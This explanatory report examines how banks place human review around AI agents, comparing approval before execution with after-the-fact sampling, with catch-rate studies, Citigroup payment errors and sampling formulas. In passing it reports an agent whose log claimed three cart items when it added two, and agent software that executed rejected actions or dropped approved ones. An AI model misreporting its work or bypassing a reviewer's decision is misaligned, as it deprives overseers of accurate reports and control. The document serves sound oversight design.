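# Approval before execution and sampling after it for AI agents in bank workflows

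## Where in an AI agent's workflow can a bank place human review?

An AI agent plans steps and carries them out through software tools, such as posting a credit or sending a letter. It is built on a language model, which is software that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text. Banks use agents to repair payment instructions, answer questions about missing transfers and handle disputed card charges, work that clerks used to do across several screens. The agent first prepares its work as a draft. Execution is the moment the draft takes effect, when money moves, a record changes or a customer receives a message from the bank. A person can check the agent's work before execution, after it, or not at all.

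Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that banks must establish not only what their own agents can do, but also the limits of delegation, the consequences of an error and who can intervene. Customers' agents raise a different problem. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, reports that five large US banks have restricted or blocked them because the banks struggle to tell what the customer authorized. A bank knows who gave its own agent instructions, but it still has to decide how much of the agent's work to review, and when.

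### What banks run in 2026

One of the fuller public accounts is Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a May 2026 case study of BNY, the New York bank that clears most US Treasury bills. BNY buys Microsoft's cloud and Copilot products. Its payments staff had to step in by hand thousands of times a day because of missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing fields. An agent now handles one narrow part of this work. It reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" means the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code, and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Microsoft does not say whether the 30 seconds include the person's review, which is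 an important omission.

Another BNY agent handles clients' questions about payments. A fund manager in Hong Kong writes at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer has not settled. The agent reads the message, judges how urgent it is, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply. A manager at the bank reviews the draft before it goes out, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026). Even with this review, clients now get same-day answers to questions that used to take days.

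At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, fraud analysts review and approve new detection rules that an AI agent proposes before the rules go live, as CommBank (2026) announced in April. The agent looks for new fraud patterns in payments data and has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Each approval determines how the bank will treat every payment that fits the rule, whereas an approval at BNY covers a single payment or email. Commonwealth Bank processes more than 20 million payments on an average day.

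Many deployments leave execution to an employee. BMO's AI Agent Assist, announced on November 6, 2026, helps with credit card transaction issues, so it is close to the example below. *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes it as a tool for the bank's own staff. *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that more than 18,000 of the bank's service representatives use EricaAssist, which summarizes why a client is calling and suggests next steps for the representative to carry out. In a sense, a person reviews everything in such a design, but an employee may not thoroughly review a prompt that arrives within three seconds during a phone call.

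Some banks let the software finish certain tasks itself. A manager at Commonwealth Bank said in iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* that about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. The system can also hand a conversation to a human specialist. BNY is careful with payments, but it has a coding agent that can write and implement improvements to the bank's software when the issue is simple enough, according to Microsoft's *Meet the inaugural class of the Frontier Firm AI Initiative*. The amount of autonomy AI has therefore differs between tasks within the same bank.

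The word "agent" covers systems ranging from a prompt on a call-center screen to software that changes other software. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' claims of AI adoption with caution because no clear definition exists. Where a bank should place review depends on which actions execute without a person.

### A dispute desk with 5,000 cases a day

The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

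An AI agent at a bank handles 5,000 disputed card charges a day. In each case, a customer wants her money back for a charge she does not recognize or a parcel that never came. The agent gets 50 of them wrong, or 1%.

Forty of the fifty errors are isolated, meaning that each is a mistake in one case with no common cause in others. For example, the agent reads an $18 receipt as $81, or confuses two purchases from the same shop. The other ten are systematic, meaning that one fault repeats in every case it affects. Here the fault is a misread rule. For example, the bank might count the days for a missing-parcel claim from the promised delivery date, while the agent counts them from the purchase date. Every day, the agent would then refuse ten customers for being late when they had claimed in time.

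The agent takes each case through six steps, and they differ a good deal in how easily the bank can take them back.

1. The agent reads the claim. The bank can undo this at no cost, because nothing has left the draft. If the agent misunderstood the customer, it can read the claim again.
2. It retrieves records, such as the transaction, the delivery details and the customer's earlier disputes. The bank can repeat this freely too. There is one wrinkle: if the agent opens customer records it had no need for, no later correction closes them again.
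3. It applies the rules and reaches a decision. The misread rule does its work at this point, but the decision is still a draft, and the bank can throw it away for nothing.
4. It posts a credit or refuses one. This is the first execution that the customer can feel, and the bank can undo it only at a cost.
5. It writes to the customer. The bank cannot undo this. It can send a second letter, but the customer has read the first one and may have acted on it.
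6. It updates the file. The bank can correct the entry at a cost, which grows with time, because other staff and other systems rely on what the file contains.

At step 4, a credit and a refusal can go wrong in different ways. Banks often post a provisional credit, which the customer can spend during the investigation and the bank may take back if the claim fails. Pega, a software supplier, notes that the final resolution often takes weeks or months even when the bank has given provisional credit. The bank can reverse the credit on its books, but if the customer has spent the money by then, the bank has to collect a debt from somebody who thought the matter was closed.

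A wrongful refusal can be harder to repair than it looks. The bank still has the money and could pay it out tomorrow, but it first has to find out about the mistake, and a customer who believes the refusal letter will not call. If she missed a rent payment in the meantime, the late credit does not make that payment on time.

Gradient Labs, which sells an agent for card disputes, describes a workflow that runs from the first intake questions to the submission of a chargeback, the bank's demand through the card network that the merchant's side return the money. The agent does the manual work, and then a person gives the final approval. A chargeback involves parties outside the bank, so withdrawing a wrong one takes more than correcting the bank's own records.

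Steps that each look correct on their own can also combine into an error. Suppose the agent correctly refuses a credit at step 4 but then picks the letter that announces one at step 5. A reviewer who checked only the refusal would pass the case. In Daly's article, Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, says that auditors of agents have to test the whole sequence, including the transitions between actions and unexpected paths.

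### Four arrangements

Under blocking approval, the action waits until a person approves it. On the dispute desk, the natural place for this is between steps 3 and 4, when the decision is complete but has not yet affected the customer. A team reviews 5,000 cases a day, and for each one the reviewer sees the claim, the records, the proposed credit or refusal, and preferably the letter. Both BNY agents use blocking approval.

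How much this achieves depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer recognizes as wrong. If the team spots 30 of the day's 50 wrong cases, the catch rate is 60%, and the team approves the other 20, which then go out. The number of rejections does not measure the catch rate, because reviewers can also reject correct actions. Microsoft reports that reviewers at BNY sent back some of the payment agent's correct responses out of habits formed when people did the work.

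The opposite failing is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Reviewers at the dispute desk could easily develop it, because they see 99 correct cases for every wrong one. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, suggests that banks investigate reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. The report also lists forms of human oversight that overlap with the four arrangements.

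An instruction that waits for approval can miss the cut-off time, which is the latest time at which the bank still handles it the same day or in the same processing window. If a bank posts its credits at 6 p.m., a case that a reviewer approves at 6:05 waits until the next day, however quickly the agent prepared it.

Under exception-only escalation, actions execute automatically unless a rule, score or alarm sends them to a person first. The fork is at the same point, between steps 3 and 4, but most cases continue without human review. Casap, which sells dispute software, described such a fork to Tearsheet. Its models estimate how sure the bank can be about each dispute. A simple, low-risk claim with a high score can receive a provisional credit at once. The software recommends human review for complex or riskier cases, and it alerts the investigator to customers who repeatedly dispute charges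 in bad faith. On the dispute desk, a bank might hold every claim above $500 and every case with a low score. If that came to 400 cases a day, the other 4,600 would execute without human review.

With batch sign-off, a person releases a group of prepared actions with one decision, again before step 4. A supervisor might get the day's work as 20 batches of 250 cases, each batch with a list and some totals, and release them one after another. An average batch would contain two or three wrong cases. Commonwealth Bank's approval of fraud rules also covers many cases with one decision, but the analyst there judges the rule itself, while the supervisor on the dispute desk judges a batch of results and may never see the rule that produced them.

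After-the-fact sampling happens after all six steps. People inspect a chosen share of the actions that have already executed, called the sampling fraction. With a sampling fraction of 2%, staff at the invented bank would reopen 100 cases a day, and if they chose at random, they would find on average one of the fifty wrong cases. Whether they would recognize it depends, again, on the catch rate. BMO does something related for the agent as a whole. Its chief AI officer, Kristin Milchanowski, explains in American Banker's *How BMO's chief AI officer is building trust in AI models* that the bank continually evaluates every agent's performance because language models can degrade over time. Such an evaluation can reveal that an agent has become worse without showing which customers it treated wrongly.

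A bank can combine approval and sampling on the same desk. It could hold credits above a certain amount for approval, let smaller ones execute, and sample those afterwards. The Financial Stability Board mentions approval above a value threshold among its controls for agents that carry out financial transactions.

A bank also has to decide who does the checking. Banks commonly divide control into three lines of defense: the business units that do the work, independent risk and compliance functions, and internal audit. The dispute department might approve cases, the compliance function might draw its own sample, and the auditors might test whether either of them catches errors. Customers can also start a review through contestation, in which they challenge a decision and a person then reviews it. This review happens after execution, and only for customers who realize that something is wrong.

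### Preventing an error and detecting one

A check before step 4 can prevent an error, so the wrong credit never posts, the wrong letter never goes out, and the customer notices at most a delay. A check after step 6 can only detect the error, after a customer has already been without her money. The bank then has to repair what it can, and it can repair little of what happened in step 5. Detecting an error may still prevent later ones if they have the same cause.

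If a reviewer sampling completed cases finds one of the forty isolated errors, such as an $18 receipt that the agent read as $81, the bank can correct that case but learns almost nothing about the other 39. To stop an isolated error, a person or system has to check the case in which it occurs. A sample can help the bank estimate how many such errors there are and decide whether the agent is good enough, but errors affecting customers outside the sample remain uncorrected.

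By contrast, a reviewer needs to find only one of the ten late-parcel refusals, provided they recognize it as an error and trace it to its cause. Once the bank has corrected the rule that caused it, all ten errors a day stop, including those in cases nobody would have opened.

Reviewers who check cases one at a time can easily miss an error that the agent repeats. Suppose an agent decides 5,000 cases a day and wrongly refuses ten of them because a rule in its manual is badly worded. If 25 reviewers check 200 cases each, a typical reviewer sees one of the ten or none. A reviewer who overturns one will reasonably take it for a slip and move on. Unless someone collects and compares the overturned cases, the agent will make the same mistakes the next day, and the bank will depend on the reviewers to catch them again. If the reviewers learned the rule from the same manual, they will agree with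 these refusals every time.

Correcting a systematic error does not help the customers it has already harmed. If the bank discovers the misread rule after 30 days, and no earlier check stopped any of the refusals, the agent has wrongly refused 300 customers' claims. The bank then has to carry out a lookback review, which means re-examining past cases to find and compensate customers harmed by a known fault. It would search its files for missing-parcel claims that the agent refused as late and count the days again. For this, the file from step 6 has to show which rule the agent applied and the date from which it counted. If the file records only "refused", someone has to reopen every refusal from the past month to find the 300.

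## How many errors does approval before execution catch?

Under blocking approval, the agent proposes an action and the software holds it until a person decides. On the invented dispute desk, the proposal might be to credit $81 to a customer's account and send her a particular letter. The software saves the proposal and the state of the case, then waits for a reviewer to compare the amount with the receipt and approve or reject the proposal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that also let the reviewer correct the details before approving, or attach a comment. After approval, the software must carry out exactly the approved action, with the same amount and account, and only once.

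The number of errors the bank stops is the total number of errors multiplied by the catch rate. At a catch rate of 80%, reviewers stop 40 of the day's 50 errors and let 10 through, which adds up to 300 wrong decisions over 30 days. At 30%, they stop 15 and let 35 through, or 1,050 over 30 days. The bank pays for 5,000 reviews a day in both cases, and every file that goes out carries an approval, so a manager cannot tell from the files which catch rate her desk has.

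An overall catch rate can also hide a kind of error that reviewers miss entirely. If reviewers share the agent's misreading of the rule, they might catch 32 of the 40 isolated errors but none of the ten late-parcel refusals, and their overall catch rate would still be 64%.

### What people catch when they check an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents, so they were probably better than most people at spotting its mistakes.

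In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Among completed attempts, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.

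The second study tested whether a better summary would help. Participants looked at finished answers and judged whether they were correct, using one of three displays:

| Display | Share of wrong answers that participants judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Written explanation with citations | 52% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% |

Each display had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The participants' explanations are more useful than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A late-parcel refusal on the dispute desk would look reasonable too, because the agent found the purchase and claim dates, counted the days and applied the limit. The mistake is the agent's choice of starting date, which a list of assumptions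 might show but a flowchart would not.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's full log and compared the result with the original interface. Twelve new participants each judged four answers per interface, two of which were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, and the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average rather than 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right, with an average rating of 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Still, a 54% catch rate is not encouraging, given that half of the answers were wrong and participants knew to look for errors and spent almost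 four minutes on each answer. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 disputes a day would take more than 300 staff hours.

People outside the technology industry did about as well in a different task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action caught about 60% of these, letting through 96 of 238. They took about eight seconds per decision.

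Results for individual actions varied widely around the average. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the agent to phone the airport, which nobody had requested, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Some of those who allowed the phone call may have thought it was a good idea. A bank's reviewers have less freedom to approve an action on that basis, but they could still let an agent waive a fee without authority because the waiver looks helpful.

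Yan's participants also blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required. If reviewers on the dispute desk wrongly rejected the same share of the 4,950 correct cases, they would send back almost 300 a day, compared with the 40 wrong cases they would stop at a catch rate of 80%. Most rejections would then be mistakes, and whoever handles the returned cases might reasonably start to take rejections less seriously.

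### How often people click "approve"

The largest measurement comes from software development, where the AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code. The agent used to ask for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

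Anthropic had an interest in these results, because it published them to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Bank employees also have more to lose than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. The decline over the session is harder to explain by the artificial setting, since the setting was artificial throughout.

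In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the figure alone is weak evidence. On the dispute desk, where 99% of cases are correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The figure for plans is more revealing, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. They evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge, although a developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach.

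Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. It attributes 80 of these to users who turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and 31 to prompts that showed a command without its effect. A bank would make the same mistake as those prompts if its approval screen showed an adjustment code and left the reviewer to work out that it meant refusing a customer's claim.

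A long run of approvals is also a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. Drawing on a study of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A bank that drops approval because its reviewers accepted everything for three months may be mistaking their fatigue for evidence that the agent is reliable.

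### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for two decades. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This brought the share of cancers to about 1%, which is also the error rate on the dispute desk. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and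 missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed the first time.

The radiologists could evidently see those cancers. On the best current account, people want more evidence before they report something when it is rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind, but no reliable loss in people's ability to tell targets from other items. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Larger studies found smaller shifts, so the average probably overstates the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed the misses more to drifting attention.

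It seems safe to expect that bank reviewers will miss more errors as errors become rarer, but the 30% figure should not go into a bank's risk model. A dispute reviewer compares dates and amounts rather than scanning an image for a shape, and she rarely learns whether she was right. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, the shift was larger when people received feedback after every item, so it could be smaller on a dispute desk. Some laboratory misses also happen because people press a button too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of these misses when they could correct their last answer, though later work found that this does not help with difficult searches.

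The rarity of each specific kind of error may matter most. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The ten late-parcel refusals make up 0.2% of the cases on the dispute desk. If reviewers behave like the players, they could do reasonably well on common slips but badly on these refusals, the one error that repeats.

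### Three errors at Citigroup

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%, or two of the desk's 50 errors a day. The second reviewer adds much less if they tend to miss the same errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that Wolfe's group found this in visual search, where if one searcher missed a target, the other usually did too. Citigroup has had the same problem with its own payments, without any AI agent involved.

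The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Citigroup had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. An employee using a backup screen did not delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field, and a second employee, assigned to check the entry, let it pass. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the credit posted, and Citigroup reversed it within hours. No money left the bank. An error of that size should be among the easiest to spot, but two employees missed it before execution and the bank caught it only through reconciliation after posting.

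In August 2020, a payment error at Citibank got past three people. The bank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent them almost $900 million of its own money. According to Judge Jesse Furman's opinion of February 2021, staff had to set three fields in the payment software to keep the loan principal inside the bank, and they set only one. The person who entered the payment, the person who checked it and the manager who gave final approval all believed that this was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount, and some funds were supposed to leave.

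A fourth reviewer with the same belief about the fields would not have helped, because someone had to check what the payment would do. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned his ruling in September 2022, two years after three people had approved the payment.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. According to the final notice that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority issued in 2024, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it outright. For the rest, the trader got a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which he could see the first 18 without scrolling. He dismissed it without reading the others, so the warnings stopped none of the order. The system sold $1.4 billion of shares before he canceled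 the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in total. The trader was overriding warnings about his own work, so this is not quite a case of blocking approval by a second person. It does show the value of a limit that the trader can't override, since the hard block stopped more than half of the order.

### When a decision does not control the action

AI agents do not always carry out the reviewer's decision. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models retail tasks such as canceling orders and changing addresses, and ran each test case once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions but left seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished, usually because they lost track of what the person had agreed to or asked for approval again. In one of the seven, the model had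 found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which is defensible.

The software around the models caused more trouble. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, recorded approvals for 672 actions but failed to execute 336 of them when work resumed after certain kinds of pause. A Google toolkit executed only one of two cancellations when a person's approvals for both came back together. On a dispute desk, faults like these would leave a customer without a credit that a reviewer had approved, and the file would show nothing wrong.

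The opposite fault is to execute an action that the reviewer has rejected, which defeats the purpose of review. Deng and colleagues tested 59 comparable workflows that people had published for n8n, an automation tool, and four did this after the reviewer clicked "Reject". One of those four sent the reply to the customer without checking the reviewer's answer.

An approval can also be out of date by the time the software acts on it. In a banking test, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment settled first and used part of the money. In all four trials with each model, the software made the transfer anyway. In a related test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved another, and the software executed the old one before it processed the new instruction. A longer wait for approval gives the facts more time to change, so the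 software needs to check the conditions again when it executes the transfer.

Deng and colleagues looked for cases that were likely to fail, so their percentages do not estimate how often such failures occur in working systems. A bank can find these faults with little effort before launch. It can run the same test case twice on a copy of its systems, approving it once and rejecting it once, and then check the ledger instead of the approval screen.

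### Can a bank raise the catch rate?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows with time. An agent produces more material than a person can follow, and most of it is fine, so the person falls back on quick judgments. She also no longer does the underlying work, so she loses the skill needed to notice subtle mistakes. If developers then train the agent on her approvals, they may reward it for producing work that is easy to approve. The argument builds on the "irony of automation" that psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to step in as machines do more.

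Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorize actions in the middle of a long task. They accept that better tools help, but don't expect clearer explanations to solve the problem, because explanations can also create unwarranted trust. This fits the overconfidence in the third browser study. Their evidence on lost skills comes mostly from other kinds of work, and nobody knows how quickly a dispute clerk would lose hers. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, according to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*.

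Mitchell and colleagues want organizations to support and test reviewers rather than give up on review. They propose, among other measures, planting known errors in the agent's work. Airports already use software to test screeners this way. It inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, notifies screeners when they find one, and identifies those who need more training.

The evidence that planted errors improve detection is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that rarely appeared among Ls. Adding test images with known targets throughout the task raised the share of real targets the students found, with almost no increase in false alarms. When the students had to look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the test images contained it. Chen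 and Howe compared one reader who also received planted cases with two readers who received none, at the same workload. In their more realistic experiment, planted cases raised both correct detections and false alarms, and they advised against a clinical trial.

A bank that plants misread receipts may therefore get reviewers who are good at spotting them. It can plant the late-parcel error only after someone has understood the rule correctly, and at that point it can fix the agent instead.

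Planting errors is a more dependable way to measure the catch rate. If a bank plants 100 wrong cases over a month and its reviewers reject 60, it can estimate the catch rate at 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. The bank also has to make sure that no planted case executes if a reviewer approves it.

There is also some support for limiting reviewers' workload. Once tired, Anthropic's testers refused only one dangerous command in 20. A reviewer who tired as fast would be in that state for 150 of the 200 disputes they check in a day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. However, there is no sign in Yan's study that fewer requests made people stricter. One group set standing rules in advance and so faced 11 requests on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the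 excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action. The two groups did not see the same mix of requests, though, because some people's rules had already blocked certain actions.

The easiest measure to obtain is the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, because a bank already has the data. It can also record how long each review takes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer when cases become more complex. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to improve the metric. For example, a reviewer who knows that the bank investigates anyone with a 100% approval rate can occasionally reject a correct case to avoid scrutiny.

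Even an accurate override rate doesn't show how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose two reviewers each check 200 of an agent's dispute decisions, two of which are wrong, and each rejects two. If the first rejects the two wrong decisions and the second rejects two correct ones, both have an override rate of 1%, but their catch rates are 100% and zero. To tell them apart, the bank has to plant cases whose answers it knows or have someone else recheck a sample of their decisions.

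## How much does sampling after execution find, and how soon?

With 2% sampling, the hypothetical dispute desk needs 100 reviews a day instead of the 5,000 required for approval before execution. Most isolated errors will fall outside the sample, and a repeating error will keep harming customers until a reviewer catches it.

### From a sample to a correction

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and its examiners often test a bank's work by sampling. A bank can check an AI agent by following much the same steps as those in the OCC's handbook for examiners, *Sampling Methodologies* (2020).

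Sampling starts with defining the population, the full set of cases the sample is meant to represent. In one of the handbook's hypothetical examples, examiners test how a bank handles claims about electronic transfers. The bank's auditors have already tested some claims from the past 12 months, so the examiners sample from the remaining claims, and their conclusion covers only those. The dates of the cases also limit the conclusion. If the dispute agent gets a new language model on June 15, a sample from May is poor evidence about July, and a sample from all of June mixes cases handled by two different agents.

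The bank then draws the sample, and reviewers check each case against a standard, such as the card network's rules. The standard must not be the badly worded manual that misled the agent. Ideally, reviewers decide each case before they see the agent's answer, because people who read an agent's reasoning first tend to find it reasonable.

Next, reviewers classify the errors and trace their causes. The OCC warns that errors can seem immaterial one at a time and tells examiners to check whether errors that look isolated share a root cause. On the dispute desk, a reviewer who overturns a late-parcel refusal should pay the customer and also find out why the agent counted from the purchase date.

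Finally, the bank corrects past cases and changes the agent. OCC examiners who see signs of a systemic problem may stop sampling early and consider whether the bank should review past cases for harmed customers. If they stop early, they can no longer use the sample to estimate the error rate. After changing the agent, the bank needs a fresh sample because the old one came from the previous version.

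### What a 2% sample finds

Reviewers find an isolated error only if the sample includes the case and they recognize the mistake. The share of isolated errors they find is therefore f × h, where f is the sampling fraction and h is the catch rate. With f = 2% and h = 80%, that share is 1.6%. Reviewers find about 19 of the 1,200 isolated errors the agent makes in 30 days.

When a fault repeats, each wrong case gives the reviewers another 1.6% chance of discovering it. On average, the fault produces 1/(f × h) = 62.5 wrong cases, including the first one they catch. The misread rule causes ten wrong refusals a day, so the reviewers find it after about six days on average, plus the delay before they review the case.

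How long a fault goes undiscovered depends heavily on luck. The chance that reviewers still haven't found it after k wrong cases is (1 − f × h)^k. They have an even chance of catching the misread rule within 43 refusals, or a little over four days, and a one-in-twenty chance of still missing it after about 186 refusals, or almost 19 days. The time also depends on how often the fault occurs. A fault that affected one customer a week would still take an average of 63 cases to find, but those cases would take 63 weeks to occur. This helps explain how sampling has missed some faults for years.

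Delay after execution adds to the harm. If a fault produces r wrong cases a day, and staff repair the agent d days after it executes the first case that reviewers catch, the average total is 1/(f × h) + r × d wrong cases. Suppose reviewers open cases three days after execution, and staff need another two days to trace the cause and change the agent. Those five days add 50 wrong refusals, for a total of about 113.

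| Sampling fraction | Reviews a day | Isolated errors found a day, out of 40 | Wrong refusals up to the first catch | Wrong refusals up to the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.3 | 125 | 175 |
| 2% | 100 | 0.6 | 63 | 113 |
| 10% | 500 | 3.2 | 13 | 63 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 32 | 1 | 51 |

These figures are illustrative and assume a catch rate of 80%. Raising the sampling fraction from 2% to 10% takes 400 more reviews every day and spares about 50 customers each time a repeating fault appears. Cutting the delay from five days to one spares 40 customers without any extra reviews. A bank that wants to limit repeating faults should probably speed up its reviews and repairs before it enlarges the sample. Faster reviews don't find more isolated errors, because the number found rises only in proportion to the number of reviews.

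A bank may also want to know how likely a given number of reviews is to catch at least one error. If p is the error rate and h is the catch rate, one random review catches an error with probability p × h, and n reviews catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p × h)^n. Veterinarians use the same formula, with the test's sensitivity in place of the catch rate, to judge whether testing would have revealed an infection in a cattle population (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*).

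One day's 100 reviews have a 55% chance of catching at least one of the agent's errors, but only a 15% chance of catching a late-parcel refusal. Small samples reliably find errors only when errors are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the audited work fails. If 1% of cases are wrong, even perfect reviewers need to check 459 cases to have a 99% chance of finding an error.

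The catch rate is the least certain number in these formulas. At 54%, the rate in the browser study described earlier, the misread rule would produce an average of 93 wrong refusals before the first catch. If the reviewers share the agent's misunderstanding, h is zero and no sample is large enough.

### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers check 300 random cases and find no errors, the agent's error rate could still be as high as 1%. The rule of three gives this upper limit, with 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of cases checked. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

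If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is 4.9%, and it is lower still at higher error rates. A bank that finds no errors in 300 random cases can therefore rule out an error rate above 1% with about 95% confidence.

The OCC calculates the number of cases to sample, n, as ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, C is the confidence level and p is the error rate that examiners want to show the bank doesn't exceed. For 95% confidence, they need 299 cases if p is 1% and 99 if p is 3%. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so 299 cases are enough whether the bank handled 5,000 disputes or five million. Examiners must choose both percentages before they pick the cases, and they may not change them afterward.

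The limit rises quickly when reviewers do find errors. In the OCC's tables, it is 1.58% with one error in 299 cases and 2.57% with three. The dispute agent, which gets 1% of its cases wrong, would produce about three errors in a sample of that size. The bank could then be 95% confident only that the agent gets no more than 128 cases a day wrong, when the true number is 50.

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of errors, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit on the error rate of 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%, and the bank needs about 375 clean reviews to lower that limit to 1%.

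An upper limit on the error rate can be correct even when the agent has a serious fault. If the agent's only fault were misreading the late-parcel rule, and this made 0.2% of its decisions wrong, reviewers who never missed an error would still find none in 300 cases 55% of the time. The bank could then truthfully report an error rate below 1% while refusing ten customers a day who had claimed in time.

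### Which cases to draw

If reviewers check 100 of a day's 5,000 cases and find one error, they know only that between one and 4,901 cases are wrong, since nobody has checked the other 4,900. The bank can narrow this range if it chose the 100 cases at random.

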